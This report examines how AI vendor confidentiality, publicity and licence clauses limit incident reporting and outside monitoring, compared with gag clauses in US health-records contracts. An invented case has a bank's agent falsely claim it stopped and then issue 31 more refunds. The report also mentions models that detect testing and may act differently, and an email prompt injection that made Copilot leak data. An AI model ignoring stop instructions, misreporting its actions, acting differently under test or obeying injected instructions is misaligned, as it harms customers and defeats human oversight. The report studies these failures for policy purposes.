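# Confidential vendor terms and what outside monitors can learn about AI systems

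## Who can see how an AI system behaves in use

Most organisations that use an AI system buy access to it from another company. The contract usually contains confidentiality clauses, which make certain information secret, including some of what happens while the system is in use, and restrict who may receive it. Businesses of every kind sign such clauses, mostly without harm to anyone. The clauses matter more with AI systems because these can fail in ways that nobody found before release, and the people who run a system day to day are often the first to know of a fault. Their contracts and the law determine what they may tell others about it.

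### The parties

The developer is the company that builds the AI model or system and sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Contracts often call it the vendor or provider, and its vendor terms are the contract, licence and usage rules it sets. The user organisation is the company or public body that buys the system and uses it in its own work. Contracts call it the customer, and EU law calls it the deployer. Often a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, runs the developer's model on its own computers and resells access to user organisations. The system's work also affects people such as bank customers, patients and benefit claimants, who sign none of these contracts and may not know that an AI system had any part in their case.

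Outside monitors track how AI systems behave without being a party to the sale. Some are evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test or review its systems by agreement. Others are regulators, incident databases that collect records of harmful events, and unaffiliated researchers, who have no agreement or legal powers and only the access the public has. How much these monitors can see varies widely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a spectrum with a few embedded evaluators at one end, who get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, and many auditors at the other, who have more independence and much less access.

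### What there is to know, and who holds it

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating tools such as a browser or a payment system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to explain an incident, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. The table gives a slightly broader list.

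| Kind of information | What it contains | Who holds it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | The text that users send and the text that the model returns | The user organisation, if it keeps them; for a limited time, often the company that runs the model |
| Activity logs | A step-by-step record of an agent's work, including its written reasoning, its use of tools and any errors | The user organisation, or the firm that built the agent |
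| Incident reports | Accounts of harmful or unintended events | Whoever wrote the report and whoever received it |
| Test results | Findings from trials before and after release | The developer; an evaluator or user organisation for tests of its own |
| The developer's internal records | Training data, changes between versions, safety problems found in development | The developer |

Who can see prompts and responses depends on who runs the model. When an organisation buys directly from the developer, the developer usually keeps a copy for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, though approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing.

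When a customer buys through a cloud company, the developer can be unable to see any of the system's use. According to *Data protection*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that its own staff operate, and developers cannot access the logs or the customers' text. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for the OpenAI models it hosts. If its monitoring flags text as possible abuse, authorised Microsoft employees may read it, but OpenAI may not. Buying through a cloud company does not always keep data from the developer, however. When Microsoft sells Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic operates them and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) noted that flagged text can then go to Anthropic's own review team, and quoted an anonymous practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, refused to use the models that way. That is one person's forum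 comment, but it fits what the security research firm Securosis wrote about Amazon's service, that regulated firms chose it because developers never saw their data.

Securosis was protesting at the time because Amazon had just changed its terms. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention*, a customer guide, described a setting that let Amazon share prompts and responses with model developers, and certain models required it. By November AWS had labelled that setting legacy, stated that it shared no content with developers, and assigned human review to its own staff for the few models whose developers insist on it. A user organisation still relying on the June text would have been wrong about who could read its prompts.

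Activity logs are less complete. On Amazon's service, full recording of prompts and responses is off until the customer turns it on, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a personal study note and so a weak source. Even a developer that holds the text may not be able to reconstruct what happened, because an agent sends the model many separate requests during one task. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic study, Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests made through its public interface into whole sessions.

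Most of what developers know about their own products stays with them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of the information about training data, safety problems during development and the results of internal evaluations remains undisclosed, and some of it is proprietary. Regulators and buyers both lack this information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that public bodies rely largely on information from the seller when deciding whether to adopt AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, cites the finding that developers themselves do not know how people use their models unless a user organisation monitors this and passes the information on. Workshop participants called the general condition "information asymmetry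 in monitoring".

Ezell and colleagues found that the leading incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions and contain none of the logs, system details or tool information that would explain a failure.

### Where the secrecy comes from

Several legal devices, including the confidentiality clause discussed above, restrict what outsiders can learn about an AI system, and a single contract often combines them. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise, usually in a separate document, not to pass on information that the signer is about to receive. It can also give outsiders more access, since a company will show a signer things it would never publish. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats non-disclosure agreements as a way to limit who learns a secret while still letting a trusted third party conduct an expert audit.

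A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. No office registers trade secrets, and a company simply asserts that it has one. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) points out that outsiders have very little recourse for checking whether the claim has any basis in law. The worry behind the claim can still be real. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary customer access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a competing model on its outputs.

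Licence restrictions limit what a buyer or user may do with a product, for instance by forbidding certain kinds of testing. They allow a company to respond to a safety finding by disputing whether the testing was permitted. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of hackers who broke into a series of Diebold voting machines and manipulated them. Diebold responded by citing "potential violations of licensing agreements and intellectual property rights". Researchers who examine AI systems uninvited run similar risks. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), even auditors under contract get access only on the terms of the company they audit.

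The last group of duties is owed to people outside the contract. Data protection law restricts the sharing of personal information, and doctors, lawyers and, in many countries, banks owe their clients professional secrecy. The two parties cannot waive a patient's rights, even if they waive the confidentiality clause between themselves.

Developers and the organisations that use their AI systems keep different information confidential, and outside monitors lack access to both kinds. The developer protects its training methods, test results and safeguard designs, so a bank or hospital cannot learn about weaknesses the developer has already found. The user organisation protects its clients' data and its own ways of working, so the developer cannot see failures that happen on the premises. Removing names from the data does not solve this second problem. In *Customer data for AI use*, a lawyer's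 commentary, Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that hands over twenty years of equipment-failure records with every name and serial number deleted. A competitor could still learn from the records which patterns of vibration and temperature come before a breakdown.

### Why testing before release is not enough

These barriers matter because tests before release do not catch every serious fault. Rao and colleagues give several reasons for this. Tests take place in controlled settings that leave out most of the variety of real use. The same model can produce different results from the same instruction. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

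AI systems are particularly hard to monitor on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. During limited use by its own staff, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that one cause was the model's less reliable retention of instructions over long runs. Agents are also working for longer outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that, in the longest sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. It concluded that effective oversight of agents would need new infrastructure for monitoring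 after release.

OpenAI could learn so quickly because it both developed and used the system, so no contract restricted its engineers' access to the logs. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that use by outside customers produces user reports, independent research and press coverage, while use inside the developer does not, so the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose. In-house use therefore gives the developer the best view of a system and outsiders the worst, and selling it to customers partly reverses this.

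Other faults become apparent only across many users. A single strange answer looks like chance, but the same answer in forty organisations is a defect, and someone needs access to data from all of them to notice it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends collecting this kind of usage data. The obstacles it names are privacy, the lack of infrastructure for sharing, and the difficulty of drawing conclusions about effects from raw data.

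### An invented example: the bank's agent

In this fictional case, a bank buys a developer's model through a cloud company and builds an agent on it. The agent works through a queue of disputed card payments, refunds the small ones and writes to the customers. Two hours into a run, an employee notices that some refunds are wrong and types an instruction to stop. The agent replies that it has stopped, but it issues 31 more refunds over the next eleven minutes, until a colleague cancels its access to the payment system.

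There are at least three possible explanations. The model may have lost track of the instruction late in a long run, which would be the developer's problem and would affect its other customers. The bank's own code, which passes messages between the employee, the model and the tools, may have delivered the instruction too late. Or the payment system may have kept executing a batch that the agent had submitted earlier. Telling these apart requires the full record, which can be held back at six points on its way out of the bank.

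1. **The log.** If nobody switched on full recording, the payment system shows 31 refunds with times and amounts, and the instruction to stop survives only in the employee's memory.

2. **The bank's own departments.** A complete log contains customers' names, balances and complaints, so few employees may read it. The legal department may treat the matter as an ordinary computer fault, correct the accounts and close the file.

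3. **The cloud company.** It may have a copy of the text. For two recent Claude models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what an automatic filter flags. Such filters look for abuse by customers, though, and a run of small refunds would probably not set one off. Nor would Amazon send the text on to the developer.

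4. **The report to the developer.** Suppose the bank does complain. Ezell and colleagues say that an investigator who wants to reconstruct an incident needs the exact version of the model, its settings and its complete inputs. The bank deletes the customers' details, and then deletes its rules for judging disputes as well, since a fraudster or a competitor would like to have them. The developer learns that an agent did not stop, and cannot reproduce it.

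5. **The developer's files.** The developer may have had similar complaints from other customers, or a test result of its own that points to the cause. Those are internal records. It can repair the model without telling anyone what was wrong, and Ezell and colleagues judge that developers have poor incentives to share such findings.

6. **The step to outside monitors.** Vendor terms may limit what the bank can publish about the system's performance, and whether it must inform a regulator depends on the law where it operates. An evaluator who sees the file at the developer's office has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement. An incident database will hear of the case if a newspaper does. The customers know only that a refund arrived and then disappeared.

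A researcher could try the same model through its public interface, but the failure might never appear without the bank's instructions, its tools or two hours of accumulated disputes.

Outside investigators can lack the information to explain even a well-publicised incident. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data. They told Microsoft, which fixed the fault, and public advisories described the attack. Ezell and colleagues reviewed the public information but could not determine why the assistant had followed the instructions. To determine that, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, they would have needed the assistant's activity logs, its reasoning traces and the documentation of its defences, none of which the advisories included.

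## Vendor terms that limit what user organisations and researchers may report

A user organisation that wants to tell outsiders about a fault has to check its contract first. Many customers buy on the large developers' published standard terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms don't forbid customers from publishing test results, but other clauses limit what they can report. A loose definition of confidential information leaves customers unsure what they may repeat, and OpenAI also bans public statements about the business relationship.

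### The published terms

OpenAI's Services Agreement applies to business customers and to anyone who builds software on its models. The table below uses the May 2025 version, except for preview products, where it uses OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). A revised agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such terms. The edition for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, still has the same definition of confidential information.

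The Anthropic column comes from the undated US government edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and, for previews, from the *Service Specific Terms*. An older standard edition, the *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), has nearly the same clauses on these subjects.

The evidence in the last column is weaker. It comes from Google's terms for US government buyers, from a copy of the terms of xAI, which develops the Grok models, and from *DeWitt Clause*, a forum post that quotes Google Cloud's service terms. All three sources are undated.

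| Subject | OpenAI (May 2025; previews, November 2026) | Anthropic (undated) | Google and xAI (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Business, technical or financial information that the discloser labels confidential or that the recipient should reasonably understand to be so; includes prompts and responses | Information that a party labels confidential or would reasonably understand to be so; prompts and responses count as the customer's | Google: the recipient may use the other side's information only for the contract and must protect it with reasonable care |
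| Publishing tests | No ban | No ban | Google: only with its written consent and the details needed to repeat the test, according to the forum post |
| Preview products | "As-is", with no added duty of secrecy | "As-is", with no added duty of secrecy; Anthropic's liability is at most $1,000 | xAI: confidential |
| Feedback from the customer | OpenAI may use it without restriction or payment | Anthropic may use it without obligation to the customer | Google: may use it without restriction or obligation |
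| Exceptions to secrecy | Information that is public, already known, received from a third party or independently developed; disclosure required by law | The same, without "already known" | Google: people who need to know |

### How far the clauses reach

Both OpenAI and Anthropic treat information as confidential if the recipient should have understood it that way, even if nobody labelled it. This rule stops the developer from passing on the customer's prompts and the customer from passing on what the developer reveals in the course of business, such as prices, product plans or an engineer's explanation of a fault.

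OpenAI makes some documents confidential whatever they contain, including the reports of its outside security auditors. European-style data protection law can entitle a customer to inspect how a supplier handles personal data, but OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* makes the results of such an inspection OpenAI's confidential information too. In the government edition, the customer also pays for the inspection. These inspections cover data handling, not the model's behaviour, but a customer that found a serious weakness during one could not publish it.

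The customer may share confidential information only with people who work for or advise the customer, need the information for that work and accept the same duty of secrecy. This excludes regulators, incident databases and researchers. Both companies allow disclosures that the law requires, and some laws override such clauses for particular reports, but neither company makes an exception for voluntary safety reports by customers.

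OpenAI's agreement also has a "No Publicity" clause. The first half is an ordinary marketing rule about names and logos. The second half bars either party from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party or this Agreement" without written permission each time. This appears to cover a fault report that names the supplier, because the report would reveal the relationship.

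In January 2024, Anthropic had a similar rule that barred either party from making public statements about the customer's use of Anthropic's services without the other's permission. Its March terms for Claude models sold through Google had the same rule (Anthropic, 2024). By May, the standard terms had replaced this rule with one that let Anthropic name its customers publicly. By June 2025, according to the text that ConductAtlas reproduces, customers could opt out of being named.

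Google appears to be stricter about tests. The forum post quotes a clause that lets customers test Google's cloud services but requires Google's written consent to publish the results. Programmers call a ban on publishing test results a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose published comparisons annoyed the software company Oracle in the 1980s. The post was about a database, and Google may have changed the wording since. But the clause comes from the general part of the service terms, so it appears to cover AI models as well.

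Buying an AI model through a cloud company can add restrictions. Anthropic requires customers who get Claude this way to follow the cloud company's policies and agreements too. If Google's testing clause still stands, a customer who buys Claude from Google may need permission to publish a comparison that a direct customer of Anthropic could publish freely.

Developers release preview products early so that customers can try them. OpenAI warns that its previews have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its finished services. Reports from customers would be most useful at this stage, but xAI's terms prevent them by treating previews as its confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic add no such confidentiality duty for previews in their general terms. However, Anthropic may require customers to accept further terms before they join programmes that give approved customers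 access to certain models or capabilities.

Customers who breach confidentiality also risk more under OpenAI's agreement than under Anthropic's terms. In most disputes under OpenAI's agreement, neither side can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but breaches of confidentiality are an exception. Total liability is normally limited to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. That limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI might argue that publishing a document on purpose qualifies. OpenAI can also ask a court to stop the disclosure. Anthropic's terms keep both the bar on claiming indirect losses and the limit on total liability when a party breaches confidentiality.

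Even a formal complaint from a customer may leave no public record. OpenAI's standard agreement sends most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and Anthropic's 2024 terms did the same. Researchers who study product failures in other industries can often read court papers, but a claim that an AI model malfunctioned would usually produce none.

### How a report stops at the legal department

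Suppose the bank whose agent kept issuing refunds after an employee told it to stop had bought its model directly, on terms like OpenAI's. The employee writes a one-page account for an incident database. She names the model and quotes the agent's false statement that it had stopped. She also writes that one of the developer's support engineers told her this sometimes happens late in long runs. Then she sends the page to the legal department for approval.

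The lawyer can clear the quotation from the agent quickly, because the bank owns the model's responses. The engineer's remark is harder to clear. Nobody labelled it confidential, but it is technical and unpublished, so the developer could plausibly argue that any customer should have understood it to be secret. The exception for independently developed information covers what the bank saw for itself, but not the engineer's explanation, which came from the developer. Without that explanation, the account describes some wrong refunds and gives outsiders little reason to suspect the model rather than the bank's own software.

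Naming the model is a separate problem because it discloses who supplies the bank. The lawyer could ask the supplier for permission, but the supplier would then be approving publicity about its own fault while the bank depends on it for a fix. The contract also sets no deadline for an answer.

If the lawyer approves the report and has misread the contract, the bank could face a claim for damages and lose the service. Holding the report back breaks no term, and nobody outside will notice. She tells the employee to wait until the legal position is clearer. The report stays in a folder, although no clause clearly prohibited it and nobody at the bank set out to hide the fault.

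The contract still allows the bank to complain to the developer, but gives it little reason to write a good report. The developer may use the feedback as it likes and owes no reply, and OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee that it will correct defects. If the bank attaches its logs to a complaint, OpenAI's duty to keep customer content secret covers them, but its right to use feedback without restriction arguably does too. The agreement does not settle which rule prevails. The bank can avoid the question by removing the logs, but then the developer cannot reproduce the failure.

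This analysis is based on the wording of the clauses, so it cannot show how often lawyers stop reports in practice. Hospital software contracts have a longer record of real cases.

### What customers may still do

The terms allow customers to report more than a cautious legal department might assume. They let a customer publish its own prompts and the responses it received, although its duties to clients and patients still apply. A customer may test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, compare them and publish the scores. It may also describe faults it observed itself, provided it leaves out what the developer told it in confidence. Anthropic's customers may also name the model they use.

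OpenAI goes further and welcomes publications about its models in its *Sharing & publication policy*, on the grounds that the wider world should be able to evaluate the models and understand their weaknesses. The policy is old enough that its sample wording refers to GPT-3, but the Services Agreement still incorporates the policy. When OpenAI's documents conflict, however, general policies such as this one rank below the customer's signed order, the terms for specific services and the agreement itself, in that order. A customer who relied on the invitation could therefore find that the ban on public statements overrides it.

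An OpenAI customer could avoid that ban by leaving out the supplier's name. Readers of the bank's report would then learn only that an agent had ignored an instruction to stop, and other organisations running the same model would not know that the warning concerned them.

The terms also require very little reporting. OpenAI's customers must tell the company about unauthorised access to their accounts, and Anthropic's customers must tell it about compromised accounts. OpenAI must tell customers about breaches of personal data, within 72 hours in the government edition, and about updates that materially reduce what the service can do. Neither OpenAI nor its customers are required to tell the other if the model behaves dangerously.

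One document that comes close is OpenAI's addendum for customers of its service approved under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving the security of cloud services. It requires customers who build their own applications to notify OpenAI if they detect notable spikes in severe abuse. This duty concerns people who misuse the system, so it would not cover the runaway refunds. But OpenAI has evidently found it practical to make some customers watch for abuse and report it, and it could write the same duty for serious malfunctions.

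### Contracts that public bodies release

Large customers negotiate changes to the published terms, and in OpenAI's case anything in the signed order overrides the standard text. The negotiated terms are mostly secret, partly because the ban on public statements covers the agreement as well as the customer's relationship with the vendor. A negotiated contract could be more open than the published one or much more restrictive, and outsiders cannot tell which. The best evidence comes from public bodies, whose contract terms sometimes become public.

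Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government, publishes the editions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms that apply to its federal customers. The OpenAI edition has the approval stamp of the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for other federal agencies. Comparing this edition with the standard agreement gives some idea of what a powerful buyer can change.

The government edition of OpenAI's agreement omits several clauses that make customers cautious. It does not state that a breach of confidentiality causes harm that money cannot repair, and it does not require arbitration. The standard agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer for breaking its rules, but the government edition allows suspension only for legal requirements and security emergencies. Material changes to the government edition need the agency's signature, whereas ordinary customers accept changes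 by continuing to use the service.

The clauses on information changed much less. The government accepted the same definition of confidential information, the same right for OpenAI to use feedback and the same ban on public statements. Its edition is stricter on one point, because it lists confidentiality among the clauses that continue after the contract ends and the May 2025 agreement does not.

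Federal agencies must also answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. OpenAI's terms require an agency to give the company a reasonable opportunity to review and object before releasing its confidential information. Anthropic's terms require advance written notice so that the company can look for exemptions in the Act. More generally, a party that the law compels to disclose the other's secrets must "fully cooperate" with efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure.

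These documents are limited evidence because they are framework terms for many agencies, and an individual agency's order can add to them. Procurement laws also force some of the changes for the US government, and a regional hospital or a small bank could not expect the same concessions. Still, the negotiators removed penalties and left the definition unchanged, which suggests either that developers defend the definition harder than the penalties or that the buyer never treated the definition as a safety issue.

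### Researchers outside the contract

An unaffiliated researcher who opens an account to use a model's public interface accepts the same terms as any company building software on the model. Much safety research is red teaming, which means trying to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. This can breach OpenAI's agreement, which bars customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception for research. The agreement also bars them from trying to discover the service's underlying components.

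The developer can respond by closing the account. OpenAI may suspend access for a violation of its agreement or policies, without warning where necessary. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to suspend access if it reasonably believed that a customer was breaking its usage policy. A suspension can end a study halfway through. The researcher may also face a legal claim, and OpenAI's agreement also lets it claim indirect losses for a breach of its use restrictions. These terms can discourage research even if the developer never sues anyone, because a researcher cannot know in advance how the company will interpret an experiment.

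In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a safe harbour to remove that uncertainty. The idea comes from computer security, where companies promise legal protection to people who look for weaknesses in good faith and follow agreed rules. Under the proposal, AI developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing it. To keep the second promise, a developer has to tell researchers from people who only claim to be researchers, so the proposal suggested that universities or nonprofit organisations could vouch for applicants, and that researchers could appeal if a developer closed their accounts by mistake.

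A 2025 proposal recommended a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, so that developers receive the details they need to reproduce the problem. It also recommended that developers run disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of safety faults as well as conventional security holes, and that protect the people who report them. It called for a shared centre to pass reports on to affected developers, because the same attack often works on models from several companies, and a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed.

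Developers have since put parts of this into their policies. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, which defines good faith for people who find and report weaknesses, and the sharing policy directs researchers there with "any safety or security issues". This gives researchers a place to report, but the legal protection is less certain because the Services Agreement names the policies that form part of the contract and the disclosure policy is not one of them. A researcher accused of bypassing safeguards could cite the policy, but the Services Agreement also includes a clause making it the entire agreement between the parties.

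OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which offers subsidised access, and the Anthropic approval programmes mentioned above widen access for some people. But the developer selects the participants, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or end a participant's access. The 2024 proposal called for independent institutions to vouch for researchers because a company has a conflict of interest when it chooses who will look for its faults.

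### The developers' reasons, and narrower clauses

Developers have good reasons for secrecy, and trade secrets are the easiest to defend. A customer's engineers may learn about unreleased products or the design of a safeguard, which competitors would like to know about. But OpenAI and Anthropic already have separate clauses against copying, which forbid reverse engineering and using the service to build competing models. The confidentiality clause could be narrowed without weakening these. It could cover documents that the developer labels secret, but exclude how the system behaves in the customer's own use and what the developer says about the cause of a fault. Developers would resist the last exclusion, with some justification, because an engineer's explanation could reveal how a safeguard works. A compromise would let the customer report that the developer had confirmed a fault, and in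 which version, without the technical detail.

Vendors also have a fair worry about bad tests, since a customer may test an outdated version, choose poor settings and publish a damaging score that nobody can check. The clause quoted from Google addresses this by requiring the details needed to repeat the test. That condition would be enough on its own, because anyone could then rerun the test and expose a bad one. Google also requires written consent, which lets it block accurate results as well as misleading ones. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses without either condition.

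The ban on public statements protects both parties from unwanted association. A developer does not want customers to imply that it endorses them, and many banks would rather not advertise their suppliers. A rule limited to marketing would prevent such associations and still let a customer name a model in a fault report. Anthropic removed its own ban in 2024, which suggests that a developer can operate without one.

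Security concerns justify the most restraint in reporting. Publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the weakness puts every user at risk, and OpenAI warns in its sharing policy that it may act to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse. In computer security, the finder usually tells the company privately and waits for an agreed period before publishing. This suits AI models less well than ordinary software, because developers cannot always repair a model's weakness with a quick update, and the same attack may work on other companies' models. Some technical details, such as the exact prompts, may therefore have to stay secret for longer, but there is much less reason to hide from other customers that the weakness exists.

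OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* already commits the company to responsibly reporting to suppliers the weaknesses that its staff discover while using or evaluating outside software. A bank or hospital that finds a fault in an OpenAI model is in the same position. A matching clause in the Services Agreement, with a contact for reports, a deadline for a reply and permission to publish a description afterwards, would give the bank's lawyer a clear answer about what the bank may report.

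## Evidence from health software contracts

The best evidence of how secrecy clauses affect reporting comes from electronic health records, the software hospitals and clinics use to keep patients' notes, order drugs and read test results. In the United States, journalists examined the contracts for this software, the federal government then restricted the secrecy clauses, and researchers compared what journals published before and after the restrictions. Most of this software is not AI, but some includes predictive models, and outside researchers have tested one of those models against its developer's claims.

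### The contracts before the rule

In March 2009 Ross Koppel, of the University of Pennsylvania School of Medicine, and David Kreda, a software designer, published a commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on hospitals' contracts for health software. According to a summary from Penn Medicine, the university's medical organisation, most of these contracts prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems that the software caused, even to other hospitals using the same product. Developers also relied on a legal doctrine about "learned intermediaries", which presumes that doctors, nurses and pharmacists can spot and correct a software mistake before it reaches the patient, so they are responsible if they miss it.

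Koppel and Kreda's examples show how much clinicians were expected to catch. Some software confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses by body weight, and some wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. Another program miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls, and a trauma team happened to notice. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm, and its contract could have barred it from warning other hospitals. Koppel and Kreda accepted that developers should not answer for misuse or for medical circumstances nobody could have foreseen. They wanted the bodies that inspect hospitals to have more power over contract terms, and legal standards that made disclosure easier.

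*Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (Aller and Weiner, 2011) reported that the American Medical Informatics Association had called clauses that shield developers from liability unethical. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, warned in 2011 that secrecy clauses contributed significantly to gaps in knowledge about the risks of health software.

Few outsiders had read the contracts until 2015, when the news organisation Politico obtained 11 of them from hospitals and health systems in three states. They covered six large developers, including Epic and Cerner. According to HealthExec, ten of the 11 had clauses that developers could use to prevent disclosure of large amounts of information about the software. MedCity News described a contract between Los Angeles County and Cerner as typical. The contract defined confidential information to include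 source code and trade secrets, but also manuals and "displays", which are what a nurse sees on the screen. A hospital that wanted to show how a confusing screen had led to a wrong dose would therefore have had to reproduce material that was confidential under the contract.

The developers replied that the clauses protected only intellectual property and were rarely invoked. Even if so, a clause can discourage reports without being invoked. David Classen, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine's report, told Politico that insiders named the confidentiality and intellectual property clauses as the biggest barriers to reporting harmful events. His account is second-hand, and 11 contracts are not enough to show how common the clauses were across the country. Healthcare Dive went further than the evidence when it reported that the contracts "blocked" hospitals from revealing problems, because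 Politico had examined the contracts' wording, not suppressed reports.

Kathy Kenyon, a former senior policy analyst at the federal office that oversees health software, thought the press had misdescribed the problem. In *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research*, a post that RealClearHealth excerpted, she wrote that lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of these contracts had never seen a true ban on disparaging the software. Doctors could complain, even publicly, but they got into trouble when a complaint conflicted with the confidentiality and intellectual property terms, which she considered too broad and unclear. Contracts also limited the "authorized uses" of the software, and some didn't make clear whether these included research. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR gag clauses hinder patient care research most of all*, she added that non-disclosure agreements gave developers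 some control over the studies that researchers did carry out, which could bias the results.

Kenyon's account is consistent with Politico's findings and more precise about the harm. A doctor could say that the software was dangerous but could not safely publish the screenshot that proved it. Researchers and other hospitals need that proof, because a complaint alone gives them nothing to check or look for in their own systems. She proposed contracts that clearly allow research and never prevent accurate reports of unsafe conditions, including reports with screenshots.

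### What the 2020 rule allows

When Politico published its review, the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) opposed the clauses but lacked the power to police them. Congress gave it that power in the 21st Century Cures Act, and ONC issued the resulting rule in 2020. The rule works through ONC's certification of health software. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that doctors and hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, need certified software to avoid payment reductions. A developer that enforces a forbidden clause risks losing its certification and much of its market.

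The rule covers six subjects: usability, security, the exchange of data with other systems, users' experiences, how people have used the software, and the developer's business practices in exchanging data. How much a user may reveal about them depends on the recipient. The table summarises *§ 170.403 Communications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| Type of report | What it may contain | What the developer may restrict |
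|---|---|---|
| Harmful events and unsafe conditions, to government agencies, hospital accreditors or patient safety organisations | Any information, including confidential and proprietary material | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity threats or unlawful practices, to government agencies | Any information | Nothing |
| Disclosures that the law requires | Any information | Nothing |
| Anything else on the six subjects, to anyone, including journals and the press | What users see and experience, with screenshots | Aspects that users do not see; intellectual property, no more broadly than necessary; more screenshots than the point requires; knowledge gained only from testing before release |

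If the agent in the bank example worked inside a hospital's certified record system and kept renewing prescriptions after a nurse told it to stop, the nurse could send a government agency a full account, including the support engineer's explanation of the fault, and the developer could not object. She could also name the product in a journal article, describe what the agent did and show the relevant screens. The engineer's explanation would be harder to publish, because the developer may restrict information about how the software works in the background. ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) gives algorithms as an example of such information.

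This arrangement solves part of the problem that the bank's lawyer faced under current AI vendor terms, because it establishes in advance that customers may publish what they observed themselves. It also lets officials see confidential material without making it public. But an incident database run by a charity would count as "anyone else" unless it qualified as a patient safety organisation, so it could receive reports of a fault's symptoms but not the developer's explanation. The rule also protects only communications about certified products.

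ONC did not enforce the contract requirements until April 2021, and developers could leave forbidden clauses in existing contracts until the next renewal or amendment. While those clauses remained, developers had to notify customers every year that they would not enforce them.

### What researchers published afterwards

Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre on human factors in healthcare, had argued for such a change. In 2018 he co-wrote an essay calling for transparency about health records and criticising contracts that required clinicians to get a developer's authorisation before sharing data on problems. He told Relias Media, in *With or Without Gag Clauses, It Is a Hurdle for ED Defendants*, that removing the clauses would make it easier for hospitals to share explicit examples of safety problems.

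Ratwani then helped to test that prediction. Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023) examined peer-reviewed articles on the usability and safety of health records and found that 7.6% included screenshots before the rule and 7.5% did afterwards. Over the same period, the share of articles that would have benefited from screenshots nearly doubled, according to the American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025). Ratwani had expected the rule to help, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

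In an earlier survey, *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, 63% of respondents said they had no right to publish screenshots for research, but 21% could do so freely and another 7% could with permission. The two studies covered different groups, and many articles don't need a screenshot, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, more than a quarter of respondents said they could publish screenshots, either freely or with permission, so contracts were probably not the only reason that few were published.

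Uncertainty about the new rights is one likely cause. Epic, a large developer of health records software, published a policy on the rule in 2021. Much of the policy restates the regulation, and its requirements don't apply to the fully protected reports to agencies (Epic, 2021). Before making anything public, however, users must either make sure that the material fits the rule or get Epic's approval. They have to check that every function visible in a screenshot belongs to a certified product, remove trade secrets, and judge whether the use is "fair use" under copyright law. If a screen shows both certified and uncertified functions, Epic encourages users to ask it for guidance. Researchers with deadlines may well leave screenshots out to avoid these steps.

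The annual notices are not much clearer. In its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, ModMed promises not to enforce any contract language "to the limited extent that" it restricts protected communications, so a hospital's lawyer still has to work out which language that is. Clinicians and researchers may never see the notice, and the American Medical Association wants health system leaders, developers and journal editors to make them more aware of the new rights.

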